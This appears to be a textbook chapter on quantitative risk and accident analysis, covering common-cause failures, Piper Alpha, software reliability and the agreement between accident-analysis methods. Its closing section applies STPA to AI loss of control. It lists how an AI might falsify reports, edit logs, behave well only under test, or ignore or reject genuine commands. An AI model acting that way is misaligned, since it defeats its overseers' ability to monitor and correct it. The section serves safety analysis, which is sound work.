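Imagine an industry in which every company has three safeguards against the same hazard. In a well-run company each safeguard fails with probability 0.01 when needed, and in a badly run one with probability 0.2. One company in ten is badly run. (The figures are invented, but the arithmetic is general.)

One safeguard fails: 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.029

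All three fail, if we multiply: 0.029³ ≈ 0.000024

All three fail, in fact: 0.9 × 0.01³ + 0.1 × 0.2³ ≈ 0.0008

The true chance that all three safeguards fail together is about 33 times higher than an analyst would get by cubing the industry-wide failure rate. The analyst would be right that each safeguard fails 2.9% of the time on average, but no company has that rate. The badly run companies, where the chance of a triple failure is 1 in 125, account for 99.9% of triple failures.

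The same mistake distorts the choice of remedy. A fourth safeguard of the same kind would cut the risk by a factor of five, not the factor of 34 that the multiplied figures imply. Halving the failure rate in the badly run companies, from 0.2 to 0.1, would cut the risk by a factor of eight without adding any equipment.

This example still understates the risk, because it treats the safeguards as independent within each company. If the badly run companies also put all three safeguards on one circuit, the risk would be higher.

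### The beta factor

For duplicated hardware, engineers often use a simpler correction that Karl Fleming, an American nuclear engineer, introduced in the 1970s. They assume that a fraction β of each part's failures come from a shared cause, such as a flood or a bad batch of seals, which disables every copy at once. The rest are independent. If each of two parts fails with probability Q, then:

P(both fail) ≈ βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

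With Q = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the shared term is 0.001 and the independent term is 0.000081. The total is about 0.0011, eleven times the 0.0001 that plain multiplication gives. Adding a third copy nearly eliminates the independent term but leaves the shared term unchanged, so the total drops only to 0.0010.

β is hard to estimate because shared failures are rare, and few plants have seen enough of their own. The international standard IEC 61508 provides a checklist for this. Engineers score how well they have separated the copies, whether the copies differ in design, and how they test them, and the score leads to a β between 1% and 10% for sensors and valves. This gives a reasonable rough estimate, but in the example above, raising β from 1% to 10% changes the answer from 0.0002 to 0.0011.

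The formula also fits organisational causes badly. A flood disables every pump, whereas poor management only makes each pump more likely to fail. If an analyst chose β to match how often *two* safeguards fail together in the three-safeguard example, the formula would overstate how often all three fail by a factor of four. For identical copies of a program that receive the same inputs, β for a design error is 1.

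### Adding managers to the model

To account for people, a study of oil shipping in Prince William Sound, Alaska, assumed that human error causes 80% of the risk and equipment the rest. The National Academies' *Overall Framework of Probabilistic Risk Analysis* explains why this crude assumption was a mistake. Almost any failure can be traced back to a human decision, so the percentage depends on where the analyst stops tracing. It also varies between systems and kinds of accident. And a maintenance error can be counted twice, as a human error and as the engine failure it caused.

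Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, a risk analyst at Stanford University, developed an alternative with Dean Murphy called the system-action-management framework, or SAM. Murphy and Paté-Cornell (1996), in *The SAM Framework*, start from the complaint that classical risk analysis describes the physical system and leaves out the reasons why its parts and operators perform as they do. Their remedy has three levels, and the analyst builds them from the bottom up:

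1. *System.* Model the physical accident, from the first event to the loss, with a probability for each step given the ones before it.
2. *Actions.* Identify the decisions and actions that change those probabilities, such as poor maintenance.
3. *Management.* Identify the budgets, incentives and staffing rules that make those actions more or less likely.

The calculation then runs downwards:

P(accident, given the management) = sum over all actions of P(action, given the management) × P(accident, given the action)

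The National Academies' example is a ship that loses its engine and drifts aground. To use invented figures, suppose a well-maintained engine fails on 1 voyage in 1,000 and a poorly maintained one on 5 in 1,000. If 10% of ships are poorly maintained, the average is 1.4 failures per 1,000 voyages. If a budget cut raises that share to 40%, the average becomes 2.6. A manager can then compare the extra 1.2 failures per 1,000 voyages with the money saved.

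The same cut may also leave the ships with less skilled crews, who are worse at regaining control once the engine stops. The analyst therefore has to calculate the probability of the whole accident under each budget before averaging across budgets. Averaging earlier would repeat the error made with the three safeguards.

### Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988 the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea exploded and burned, killing 165 people on board and two rescuers. A maintenance crew had taken a safety valve off a pump and closed the gap with a metal plate. The night shift did not know this and tried to start the pump. Vapour leaked past the plate and ignited, and the explosion cut an oil line. The fire then burst a gas pipeline from a neighbouring platform, and the escaping gas fed a much larger fire under the deck.

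Paté-Cornell (1995), in *Managing Fire Risk Onboard Offshore Platforms*, sorted the causes into the three levels. A few of them show how the levels connect:

| Event on the platform | Decision or action behind it | Organisational root |
|---|---|---|
| Vapour leaked from the pump | The night shift restarted it without knowing that the valve was missing | The permit-to-work system did not pass information between crews |
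| Fire spread quickly to the control room | Engineers kept adding equipment to a crowded deck | Pressure to produce more than the original design allowed for, on a deck as small as possible |
| Nobody ordered an evacuation | The platform's manager panicked | Little training in crisis management |
| The fire pumps did not work | The crew had switched the diesel pumps to manual start | Little concern about taking several backups out of service at once |

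The evidence is much stronger for the first row than for the second, because the public inquiry examined the permit system at length, while "pressure to produce" could also describe most oil platforms that never had a catastrophic fire. Paté-Cornell was also working backwards from a known disaster.

For the pumps she went further and drew a fault tree. Water could come from an electric pump or a manually started one, and both needed the same water feed. In her notation a plus sign means OR and a multiplication sign means AND:

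No water = W + (E + C + EP) × (A + O + MP)

W is a failure of the water feed. The first bracket holds three ways to lose the electric pump: the power source, the cables or the pump itself. The second holds three ways to lose the manual one: blocked access, no operator, or a broken pump. Multiplying out the brackets gives nine pairs, and W makes ten failure modes. (The printed list has only eight. It omits the two that combine a missing operator with failed cables or a failed electric pump.)

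No single basic event belongs to all ten modes, so the root-cause rule from Johnson's handbook would give no root cause here. Yet one fire could cause any of them. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each bracket fails 5% of the time on an ordinary day. Multiplying the two probabilities gives a 0.25% chance of losing both pumps. But if the cables run beside the access route, and 40% of fires destroy them both, then the chance of having no water in a fire, when the pumps are needed, is at least 40%.

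Paté-Cornell also modelled how the danger grows minute by minute, using a *Markov chain*, which is a list of possible states with the probability of moving from each state to each of the others in the next minute. Her chain has twelve states, ranging from a small fire in a distant module to the destruction of both the cables and the access route. An analyst multiplies the starting probabilities by the table of transition probabilities once for each minute to get the chance that the fire has reached the last state. A better fire wall lowers some of the transition probabilities, so the analyst can calculate how many minutes it delays the fire.

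She published this model in symbols, without probabilities. Its most useful conclusion is that the cables should not run along the access route, and she notes that this follows from the logic alone.

Paté-Cornell and Bea (1992), in *Management Errors and System Reliability*, found that waves exceeding the design limit accounted for only about 5% of the probability of failure in one common type of offshore platform, though engineers had tended to worry about such waves. Errors in design, construction and operation mattered far more. In an earlier article in *Science*, Paté-Cornell estimated that a better design review would cost about a hundredth as much as getting the same improvement by adding steel. She called these estimates coarse, but even if the cost ratio were off by a factor of ten, the review would still cost only about a tenth as much.

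### Bayesian networks and hybrid causal logic

A *Bayesian network* is a diagram with arrows from conditions to whatever they influence. Each item has a table of its probabilities, given the states of the items that point to it. The three safeguards can be drawn as a small network, with an arrow from "quality of management" to each safeguard. The advantage over a fault tree is that evidence about one part changes the estimates for the rest.

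Suppose an inspector tests one safeguard and finds that it does not work. The chance that the company is badly run rises from 10% to 69% (0.02 ÷ 0.029), and the chance that the other two safeguards would both fail rises from 0.4% to 2.8%. If the inspector had assumed that the safeguards fail independently, the failed test would have been a reason only to repair that one safeguard.

The tables take a lot of data to fill. An item with five influences, each rated good, average or poor, needs probabilities for 243 combinations. No company has records of that many situations, so experts estimate most of the probabilities.

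Hybrid causal logic uses a Bayesian network only for the part of the problem that needs one. *Hybrid Causal Logic Methodology for Risk Assessment*, from the University of Maryland, describes three layers. The first is a diagram of possible accident sequences. The second is a set of fault trees showing how hardware, software and surroundings could cause each step. The third is a Bayesian network that links some of the trees' basic events to their human and organisational causes. The inputs are the sequences, the trees, failure rates for ordinary parts, and probabilities, based on judgement, for people and management.

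The university's patent application, *System and methods for assessing risk using hybrid causal logic*, describes how probabilities pass from the network through the trees. The important step is to keep track of basic events that share a cause, because a program that only put each event's average probability from the network into the tree would repeat the 33-fold error.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2011), in *Quantitative risk assessment through hybrid causal logic approach*, applied a version of the method to a fire hazard at an offshore production facility. They converted the fault tree itself into a Bayesian network and reported more accurate estimates of the tree's parameters. This result concerns how the model works and is not evidence that it predicts fires. Testing its predictions would require data from many facilities over many years.

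Others have tried to replace judgement with records. In a doctoral dissertation, Halim (2019) extracted the contributing factors from investigation reports on 137 offshore fires in the United States and found that their rates changed over time, so a fixed number for "poor supervision" would soon be out of date. Such data also can't show whether poor supervision is associated with fires unless we know how often it occurred on platforms that had no fire. If supervision was poor in half of the fires and on half of the platforms without one, there is no association.

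### Can anyone know how likely software is to fail?

In its 1983 fault tree for the Therac-25, AECL assigned a probability of one in a hundred billion to "Computer selects wrong energy" and four in a billion to the computer selecting the wrong mode. Leveson and Turner found no justification for either number, and the analysis seems to have considered only failures of the computer's hardware.

Leveson argues in *Engineering a Safer World* that even careful risk analysis concentrates on things that fail, so it includes design errors only indirectly and usually omits accidents in which every part works as specified. She thinks nobody can know in advance how likely software is to behave unsafely, because programs do not wear out at a measurable rate and most of the danger comes from mistaken requirements. An engineer who understood such a mistake well enough to give it a probability could correct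 it instead.

One reply is that a perfectly predictable program can still fail at random, because its inputs arrive at random. In the second Therac-25 error, for example, the program skipped its check on every 256th pass, so an operator who pressed the button at an arbitrary moment had a 1 in 256 chance of doing so during a pass with no check. This is a real probability, but AECL could have calculated it only after finding the bug, so the example supports both sides.

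Testing might seem to be a way round this, since testers can count failures without knowing their causes. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA showed in 1993 why it does not work for the most dangerous systems. Aviation regulators expect a catastrophic failure to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. If a program fails at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing no failure in T hours is e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that the rate is below λ, testers need a failure-free run long enough to bring this down to 0.05:

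T ≈ 3 ÷ λ = 3 ÷ 0.000000001 = 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years

Testing on a thousand computers in parallel would take 340 years, and would have to start again whenever a programmer changed the code. Using separately written programs does not avoid this problem, because their failures are not independent, and testers would need just as long to show that they were.

The proof applies only to very low failure rates and to evidence from testing alone. About 3,000 tests without a failure are enough to support a claim of fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 uses, which is acceptable for some safety equipment. But the tests have to resemble real use, and AECL's first tests at Tyler did not.

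Bev Littlewood, Lorenzo Strigini and other researchers at City University in London accept the limit but deny that it makes numbers useless. With no other information, they point out, a program that has run for T hours without failing has only about an even chance of running for another T. But engineers normally do have other information, such as a mathematical proof that the code meets its specification. Suppose this makes them 90% sure that the program contains no fault at all. Let x be the chance that a faulty version would have lasted the first T hours. The chance of another T hours without failure is then:

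(0.9 + 0.1x²) ÷ (0.9 + 0.1x)

This has a minimum of 0.97, at x ≈ 0.49. So the chance rises from 50% to at least 97%, however pessimistic they are about the remaining 10%.

Littlewood and John Rushby used similar reasoning in 2012 for a complicated system with a simple backup. If the main system fails once in 1,000 uses, and there is a 1% chance that the backup contains any fault, the two will fail together at most once in 100,000 uses. Multiplying the two probabilities is valid even though the systems might share mistakes, because a backup with no faults works every time, including on the hard cases. This is a good argument for simple backups like the interlocks on the Therac-20, because it would be much harder to be 99% sure that a second large program had no faults.

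The result depends on the 90% and 1% figures, and on what counts as a "fault". A proof that code meets its specification doesn't show that the specification is right. Ariane 5's engineers could have defended a high figure for the alignment software by citing its record on Ariane 4. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, make the general point that evidence of reliability holds only for the configuration and conditions under which it was gathered.

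The City researchers' argument is stronger for a small, stable program with a well-understood job, such as shutting down a reactor when it gets too hot, while Leveson's is stronger for software like MCAS, where the danger lay in what Boeing designed the program to do. In a fault tree for software like MCAS, a single number for "software failure" obscures whether the program's intended behaviour is safe. The analyst should leave that box without a number and look for the missing constraint with STPA, the STAMP procedure for finding hazards in advance.

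### When the numbers help

Lord Cullen's inquiry into Piper Alpha recommended that British platform operators include quantified risk assessment (QRA) in their safety cases. Pape (1992), who headed the regulator's analysis branch, explained in *The Role of QRA in Offshore Safety Cases* how the recommendation would work and discussed the uncertainties in QRA results.

Risk estimates are most useful for comparing options within one system, because an error that affects both options often cancels out. They can also help inspectors decide where to look. Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck analysed the space shuttle's heat-resistant tiles and found that 15% of them carried about 85% of the risk, so inspectors could concentrate on those. The study was good, but it covered only the tiles, and the foam that destroyed Columbia in 2003 hit a carbon panel on the edge of the wing.

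Absolute figures deserve much more suspicion, especially very small ones. When the physicist Richard Feynman investigated the Challenger accident, he found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 flights, while working engineers said about 1 in 100. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights. The shuttle had flown only 25 times by the time of the accident, so someone should have asked what evidence could support the managers' figure.

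A risk estimate can also mislead when one of its assumptions is too optimistic. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA estimated that the MAX fleet would suffer about 15 more fatal crashes without a software change. The House transportation committee reported that this figure assumed 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly to a false MCAS activation, whereas only one of the three crews that faced one had saved the aircraft. Even with that assumption, the calculation showed an alarming risk.

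An analyst can guard against these problems by giving a range instead of a single figure. The National Academies recommend drawing several risk curves, for example one with a 50% chance that the true frequency lies below it and another with a 95% chance. It also helps to repeat the calculation with the least certain inputs at their plausible extremes, starting with β and the share of badly run companies, because the product of small probabilities is very sensitive to both. If the preferred option changes, the decision-maker needs to know which assumption caused the change, and spending a few weeks checking that assumption will probably help more than calculating the result more precisely.

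## Testing whether the analysis can be trusted

Agreement among analysts does not show that their analysis is correct. In the 1840s, most British doctors wrongly agreed that foul air spread cholera.

Accident analysts can make the same mistake. A method is *reliable* if different analysts who apply it to the same accident find the same causes, and *valid* if those causes really produced the accident. The doctors' judgments were reliable but not valid. An unreliable method can't always be valid, because if two analysts reach incompatible causes from the same evidence, at least one of them is wrong.

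Researchers know more about the reliability of accident analyses than about their validity, because they can measure reliability by comparing two analyses. To measure validity, they need to know what caused the accident, and for most accidents nobody knows this completely.

### How often analysts agree

Researchers have tested HFACS more than the other methods because it gives each cause one of 19 labels, which are easy to compare. *Evaluating the Reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, by Cohen and the two designers of HFACS, Wiegmann and Shappell, reviewed 14 papers from 2001 to 2014 and found that most reported acceptable agreement. Burnham (2017), of the US Air Force Safety Center, objected that only six of the 14 had specifically examined agreement between coders, and that five of those six had found HFACS unreliable.

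Three of the six papers tested a military version that divides the categories into nearly 150 finer codes. Overall agreement looked good in these papers mainly because the coders agreed about which codes did *not* apply. If two coders each pick five of 147 codes for the same accident, with none in common, they disagree about 10 codes and agree that the other 137 are irrelevant. Their raw agreement is 137 ÷ 147, or 93%, even though they have not agreed on any cause.

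A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Two coders who each picked five codes at random would agree about 93.4% of the time, so kappa in this example is slightly below zero.

Shappell replied that the finer codes are not part of HFACS, and that the military should have cut their number instead of giving up on the system. The Air Force had stopped using it for less serious ground accidents in 2015. This is a fair defence of the 19 categories against three of the papers. But by Burnham's count, two of the three papers that tested the original categories also found them unreliable, and the third used only two coders. In one Australian test, four air traffic controllers and three human factors specialists coded the causes of 14 incidents. Members of each group chose the same category as one another only about 35% of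 the time.

Training seems to make coding more reliable. In *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, Ergai, Cohen and colleagues (2016) had 125 safety professionals code 95 causes right after a two-day course, and found the results reliable overall. Two weeks later, 59 of them repeated the exercise and chose the same category 78% of the time. But five categories fell below the minimum standard for reliability, including skill-based errors and decision errors. HFACS studies most often report these two as the most common unsafe acts, so any table that ranks one above the other may be unreliable.

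The best test of Accimap and CAST used the self-driving car crash at Tempe. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023) describes how 30 safety practitioners and researchers in Queensland learned both methods and a newer one, AcciNet, which attaches causes to a network of tasks. They spent an hour analysing the crash with each method, then repeated the analyses four weeks later. The study compared each participant's two attempts, and compared the analyses by ten of the more experienced participants with one another.

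| Task | Matches with another analyst | Matches with own work a month earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Accimap: place each cause at a level | 57% | 76% |
| Accimap: draw the links between causes | 27% | 36% |
| CAST: attach each cause to a control or feedback path | 61% | 66% |
| CAST: classify the failure | 56% | 43% |
| AcciNet: attach each cause to a task | 49% | 54% |
| AcciNet: classify the failure | 44% | 56% |

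(The first column of figures gives medians and the second gives averages. The researchers wanted at least 80%.)

The figures for Accimap's links between causes are the most worrying. When one analyst drew a link, another drew the same link only about a quarter of the time, and most analysts did not reproduce their own links a month later. In a separate healthcare study, three teams drew 15, 21 and 31 links for the same case.

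When the researchers combined everything into one correlation between analysts, where 1 means identical work, CAST scored highest at 0.49, against 0.34 for AcciNet and 0.31 for Accimap. Part of this lead may come from the design of the experiment. People using CAST had 17 causes to place on a control structure that the researchers had already drawn, and drawing it is one of the hardest parts of CAST. People using Accimap had 37 causes, which can form 666 pairs.

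The researchers also gave participants the causes. This was a sensible way to isolate the effect of the method, but real investigators have to find the causes, starting from wreckage and witnesses. Agreement in real investigations is therefore probably lower than these figures, unless experience and more than an hour's work make up for the harder task.

One remedy for unreliable arrows is to make each one pass a stated test. Ladkin (2005), in *Why-Because Analysis of the Glenbrook, NSW Rail Accident*, compared an Accimap of a 1999 train collision near Sydney with a Why-Because Analysis of the same collision. In Why-Because Analysis, an analyst may link two events only if the later one would not have happened without the earlier one. This rule gives analysts the same question to answer about each link, though they can still disagree about what would have happened.

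### Several models, one accident

On 16 April 2014 the South Korean ferry *Sewol* capsized and 304 people died, most of them schoolchildren. *Four studies, two methods, one accident* (Filho, Jun and Waterson, 2018) compared four published analyses of the disaster. The two that used STAMP shared 65% of the causes they identified, and the two that used Accimap shared 38%. Analyses that used different methods shared as little as 8%. The recommendations in the STAMP analyses also covered a wider range of changes, at several levels, while those in the Accimap analyses concentrated on the system as a whole.

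The 8% overlap probably exaggerates the disagreement between the analysts, because those who split one cause into three, or describe it in different terms, will appear to disagree. *Unravelling causal factors of maritime incidents and accidents* (Puisa, Lin and colleagues, 2018) mentions an Accimap study and a CAST study of the *Sewol* that both concluded that the company, the government and the regulators shared responsibility with the crew. The 65% and 38% figures also come from a single pair of studies each, so they are weak evidence about the methods in general.

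Other comparisons show more clearly what a model can leave out. *Systems-based accident analysis methods* (2012) compares the results of separate analysts applying Accimap, HFACS and STAMP to a 2008 school outing in a New Zealand gorge on which six pupils and their teacher drowned. The original form of HFACS has no level above the organisation, so it has no place for weak government regulation of outdoor centres, while Accimap and STAMP do. However, HFACS has a standard list of failures, which Accimap lacks, and the study recommended adding such a list to Accimap.

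In *Systems thinking, the Swiss Cheese Model and accident analysis*, Underwood and Waterson (2014) compared accident analysis models using the derailment at Grayrigg in north-west England, which killed a passenger in 2007. A set of points had come apart, and track workers had missed an inspection due five days earlier. The models included Accimap, STAMP and one that Australian investigators had developed from the Swiss cheese model. Underwood and Waterson concluded that the Swiss cheese approach could still cover the whole system, despite its critics, and that STAMP might suit researchers better than working investigators because it takes so much effort.

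Puisa and colleagues were more critical of the Swiss cheese model, which they say underlies the manuals that maritime investigators use. They applied CAST to 188 reports on passenger ships and found 1,250 faulty interactions, including some between ship operators and equipment manufacturers. In their view, the official investigators had overlooked direct causes as well as organisational ones. But analysts who use CAST look for faulty interactions and will usually find some, and nobody independent checked whether the additional causes were real. Puisa and colleagues also worked from the investigators' own reports, without access to the ships or crews.

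Analysts sometimes disagree only because they chose different models. Daniels and Tudor wrote that the software in the Boeing 737 MAX met its requirements, and that engineers should therefore write better requirements. Appicharla (2023), in *The Boeing 737 MAX 8 Crashes*, objects that this ignores the latent conditions in the organisations behind the aircraft. Both are right about the facts. The requirements were wrong, and Boeing's decisions explain how they came to be wrong and stayed that way. Software engineers can act on the faulty requirements, and regulators can act on the decisions behind them.

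### Are the causes real?

Agreement between two methods does not prove that either is right, although Filho and colleagues call this overlap "validity". Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2021), in *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?*, used a stricter standard. They compared practitioners' work with an analysis by experts and found only moderate agreement for Accimap, CAST and AcciNet, a level they judged unsatisfactory. This shows that a day's training does not make people analyse accidents as experts do, but the comparison cannot establish whether the experts were right.

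Investigators can often test explanations involving hardware and software more rigorously than organisational ones, because they can recreate the failure, as the physicist at Tyler did with the Therac-25. Since nobody can rerun Boeing's years of development under different management, evidence about organisational causes has to come from comparing organisations. Most research on disasters makes that comparison difficult.

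Perrow built his theory on Three Mile Island, Vaughan built hers on Challenger, and Turner worked from British public inquiries. All three chose thoroughly documented disasters. An inquiry can compel witnesses to testify and companies to hand over documents, which a researcher cannot do at a company where nothing has gone wrong.

Imagine 1,000 plants, of which 300 leave a known fault uncorrected for a year. Three of the 300 have a disaster, and none of the other 700 does. The inquiries will find an uncorrected fault behind every disaster, even though a plant with such a fault had only a 1% chance of disaster that year. Somebody who read only the inquiry reports would be right that the faults were dangerous but would not learn how rarely they led to disaster. A regulator who closed every plant with such a fault would close 300 to prevent three disasters.

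Case studies are still worth doing because they show *how* one condition makes another dangerous. Correlating budgets with false alarms would not have revealed the problem with NORAD's filler messages.

Near misses are an easy way to get a larger and less selective sample. They have many of the same causes as accidents, and they also show what stopped the hazard. NASA has collected confidential reports from American pilots, controllers and others since 1976 and now has more than two million. People choose what to report, so the number of reports can't be used to work out how often something happens. Near misses may also differ from disasters in their causes. In 2004, Linda Wright and Tjerk van der Schaaf tested this on British railway incidents by comparing near misses, accidents that caused damage, and accidents that hurt people. Only three of 21 kinds of cause appeared in significantly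 different proportions across the three groups. This similarity is encouraging, but it may not extend to the rarest disasters.

Researchers can also compare an organisation that had an accident with a matched one that did not. When the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011 hit Japan, the Onagawa nuclear plant was closer to the epicentre than Fukushima Daiichi, and the wave there was about 13 metres high. Onagawa shut down safely. Its owner had built it almost 15 metres above the sea, while the reactors that melted down at Fukushima stood at about 10 metres. Because the natural hazard was so similar, this is good evidence that the choice of site elevation mattered, but it is weaker evidence about the two companies' cultures, since the companies differed in many other ways.

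The most demanding test of an analysis is whether it can predict an accident. When the valve stuck open at Davis-Besse in 1977, the reactor was at only about 9% of full power, and operators found the open valve after some twenty minutes. In February 1978, Bert Dunn, an engineer at the reactor's supplier, Babcock & Wilcox, wrote that the same events at full power could well have uncovered and damaged the core. Thirteen months later, the same events uncovered and damaged the core at Three Mile Island.

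Dunn's memo is more convincing than any explanation written after the accident, because Dunn made his prediction beforehand, when it could still have turned out wrong. But to judge a theory this way, we would also need to count the predictions that failed, and engineers seldom keep a list of them.

### Can good management prevent normal accidents?

The longest-running argument about organisational causes is between Perrow and a group at the University of California, Berkeley. From the mid-1980s, Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts looked for complex, tightly coupled organisations that seemed to avoid the accidents Perrow thought inevitable. They studied American air traffic control, the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant and the US Navy's nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, and called them high reliability organisations.

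An aircraft carrier lands planes about once a minute on a short, moving deck crowded with fuel and weapons, and many of the crew are around twenty and new to the job. The researchers found that the ship ran on strict rank in quiet periods, but authority moved to whoever had the relevant skill in busy ones. Even a junior sailor could stop a landing. A seaman on the *Carl Vinson* once reported that he had lost a tool on deck, where a jet engine might have sucked it in. Commanders diverted airborne aircraft to bases on land until the crew found the tool, and they praised the seaman at a ceremony the next day.

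Air traffic controllers behaved in a similar way. When one became very busy, colleagues gathered behind the screen without being told to and watched for conflicts. These observations are evidence against Perrow's argument that no organisation can be centralised and decentralised at once, since both groups switched between the two as the pace changed.

The Berkeley group also selected its cases by outcome, but it chose organisations with good safety records. It therefore could not tell whether the habits it observed caused those records, because poorly run organisations may also have ceremonies and extra people checking the work. The aircraft carriers' record also depends on the period examined. Fires on three carriers killed more than 200 sailors between 1966 and 1969, and the Navy changed its practices afterwards.

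In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan tried to decide between Perrow's view and the Berkeley view. He chose American nuclear weapons because they looked like the best case for the Berkeley view, as there had been no accidental war or nuclear explosion. He argued that if good management was the reason, the archives should contain few serious near misses and evidence of prompt learning from each. If Perrow was right, they should contain many, often partly caused by the safeguards themselves.

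Sagan found a good deal of the latter. On 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised the sabotage alarm. At another base, in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, which was the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

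In January 1968 a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule in Greenland. Its crew had been monitoring the radar station there so that commanders could check whether a sudden loss of contact with the station meant a Soviet attack. If one of the bombs had exploded, the crash would have caused a very convincing false alarm, which the flight was meant to prevent.

Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the evidence better, though he had expected the opposite. La Porte replied that the Berkeley group had asked how certain organisations had so few accidents, and had never claimed that good organisation could prevent them all. The group's supporters can also point out, correctly, that somebody stopped every one of Sagan's near misses. But the officer in Wisconsin had to improvise, so the organisation deserves little credit for that rescue.

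Critics say that neither theory can be proved wrong. The Berkeley side can explain a disaster at an admired organisation by saying that it had stopped being highly reliable, and Perrow's side can explain why a complex system stayed safe by saying that it was never tightly coupled. Leveson and several colleagues made a similar argument about air traffic control in 2009. They said that its safety does not contradict Perrow, because its designers had loosened the coupling by dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft far apart. They may well be right, but they already knew the system's safety record when they judged how tightly coupled it was.

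Both theories do better when researchers turn them into claims about rates. Frederick Wolf scored 36 American oil refineries for complexity and reported in 2001 that the more complex ones had more accidental releases of hazardous chemicals, as Perrow would expect, though they may simply have had more pipes that could leak. For the other theory, Timothy Vogus and Kathleen Sutcliffe surveyed nurses in 125 hospital units about habits like those on the carriers, such as discussing mistakes openly. Units with higher scores reported fewer medication errors and patient falls over the next six months.

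So complexity and good management probably both matter. Neither study is about disasters, and a company could reduce its everyday errors while a rare combination of faults stays in place. The strong claims, that accidents are inevitable or that good organisations can avoid them indefinitely, remain untested, and an analyst should not base a conclusion on either.

### Questions to ask of a published analysis

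1. *Who wrote it, and what could they not examine?* Look for missing parts, witnesses who refused to talk, and companies that the authors had reason to spare.
2. *Which causal model did they use?* If they do not name one, check which kinds of cause never come up.
3. *What is the evidence for each cause?* A decision needs a document or a witness, just as a broken part needs a test.
4. *What would have happened without it?* Pay most attention to the arrows between causes, where analysts agree least.
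5. *Did anyone repeat the analysis independently?* If the authors report a figure for agreement, find out whether it counts agreement about irrelevant causes.
6. *Did the same conditions exist somewhere that had no accident?* If so, the authors should explain the difference.
7. *Which rival explanation did they reject, and why?* An analysis that mentions no alternative may not have considered one.
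8. *Does the explanation predict anything that somebody could still check?* It might be a fault that should recur on a test rig, or a warning that should appear in another company's files.
9. *Would the recommendations still help if the main cause turned out to be wrong?* Airbus's new filter after the Qantas accident passes this test.

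## Applying the method to advanced AI systems

Boeing's engineers wrote down what MCAS should do, so investigators could compare the program with its specification. Advanced AI systems, such as chatbots and coding assistants, are built around a trained model, which is a very large set of numbers. A computer adjusts these numbers, using many examples, until the model's output scores well on some measure, so nobody writes the rules that the model ends up following.

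Much of the method still applies, because models run on chips that can break, companies decide when to release them, and every causal link still needs evidence. But three parts of the work are harder with a trained model.

*There is no complete specification.* Kroll and colleagues describe a model that helped decide which American patients should get extra care. Its developers used the cost of each patient's past treatment as a measure of how ill the patient was. Black patients spend less on healthcare than white patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The model predicted cost, as its developers had specified, so an analyst who checked it only against that specification would have found nothing wrong.

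*Behaviour shifts with context.* *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) points out that changing a single pixel can make an image classifier misidentify a picture. A long run of successful tests may therefore be weak evidence of how a system will handle the next input. To reproduce a failure, investigators need the exact version of the model, all the text it received and the tools it could use.

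*The system may affect the people and tools supervising it.* An AI *agent*, a model that can run programs or use the internet, may be able to change the logs that investigators will read, whereas a faulty angle-of-attack sensor cannot edit the flight recorder. An agent can also write persuasive messages to its supervisors. Investigators have to consider whether the agent could have altered each record.

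### STPA

CAST starts from an accident and works backwards. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) uses the same STAMP control structure to find hazards before an accident happens. It has four steps:

1. *Define the losses and hazards.* The analyst lists the outcomes to prevent and the states of the system that could lead to them.
2. *Model the control structure.* The analyst draws who or what controls each part, as in CAST.
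3. *Identify unsafe control actions.* A command can be unsafe in four ways: the controller does not give it when it is needed, gives it when it is dangerous, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or applies it for too long or too short a time.
4. *Identify loss scenarios.* The analyst explains why each unsafe action might occur, or why a correct command might have no effect, and writes constraints to prevent it.

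For MCAS, the command in step 3 was "move the stabiliser nose-down". MCAS could fail to give this command near a stall, give it when the aircraft was flying normally, give it too late, or keep giving it until the pilots could no longer counter it. In step 4, engineers ask why MCAS might give the command in normal flight, and one answer is that its only sensor might be wrong. Boeing could have reached that answer through analysis alone. However, the important question is easier to pick out after two crashes, and a full STPA produces many such questions for engineers to rank.

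### How people could lose control of an AI system

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere et al., 2025) uses STPA to list causes of *loss of control*, which occurs when people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down an automated system. This could happen suddenly, or over years as people come to depend on the system. It could happen even if an AI does not resist its operators, because people may stop supervising it.

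The model is a single control loop. The controllers are people, such as employees of the company that runs the AI, and the controlled process is a system that contains an AI. An *actuator* is whatever carries out the controllers' commands, such as a software update or an emergency shutdown. A *sensor* is whatever they use to observe how the system is behaving.

| Part of the loop | Ways to lose control |
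|---|---|
| Controllers' rules for acting | Safety limits are missing or vague. People relax them after a quiet period, or will not switch off a system they depend on |
| Controllers' process model | People misjudge the AI's goals or abilities, or do not notice that conditions have changed since training |
| Actuator | The AI rejects a genuine command by treating the sender as an impostor |
| Sensor | Reports are missing or wrong, or the AI has falsified them |
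| Delay | The AI acts faster than people can respond, or a correction takes too long to arrive |
| Controlled process | The AI ignores commands that conflict with its goals |

Barrett and colleagues describe three ways in which controllers can be wrong about an AI's goals. Developers may have rewarded a stand-in for what they wanted, as with the healthcare model. The AI may have learned a different goal that happened to score well in training. Or it may recognise when people are testing it and behave well only then. All three can produce the same good test results, so the controllers cannot tell from the results alone which kind of system they have.

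An AI might refuse a command because it has a goal of its own, or because it has correctly worked out that the command would create a hazard. Controllers who cannot tell which reason applies may force through a dangerous order. One sensible constraint would be to require the AI to report its objection and wait, though this only works if waiting is safe.

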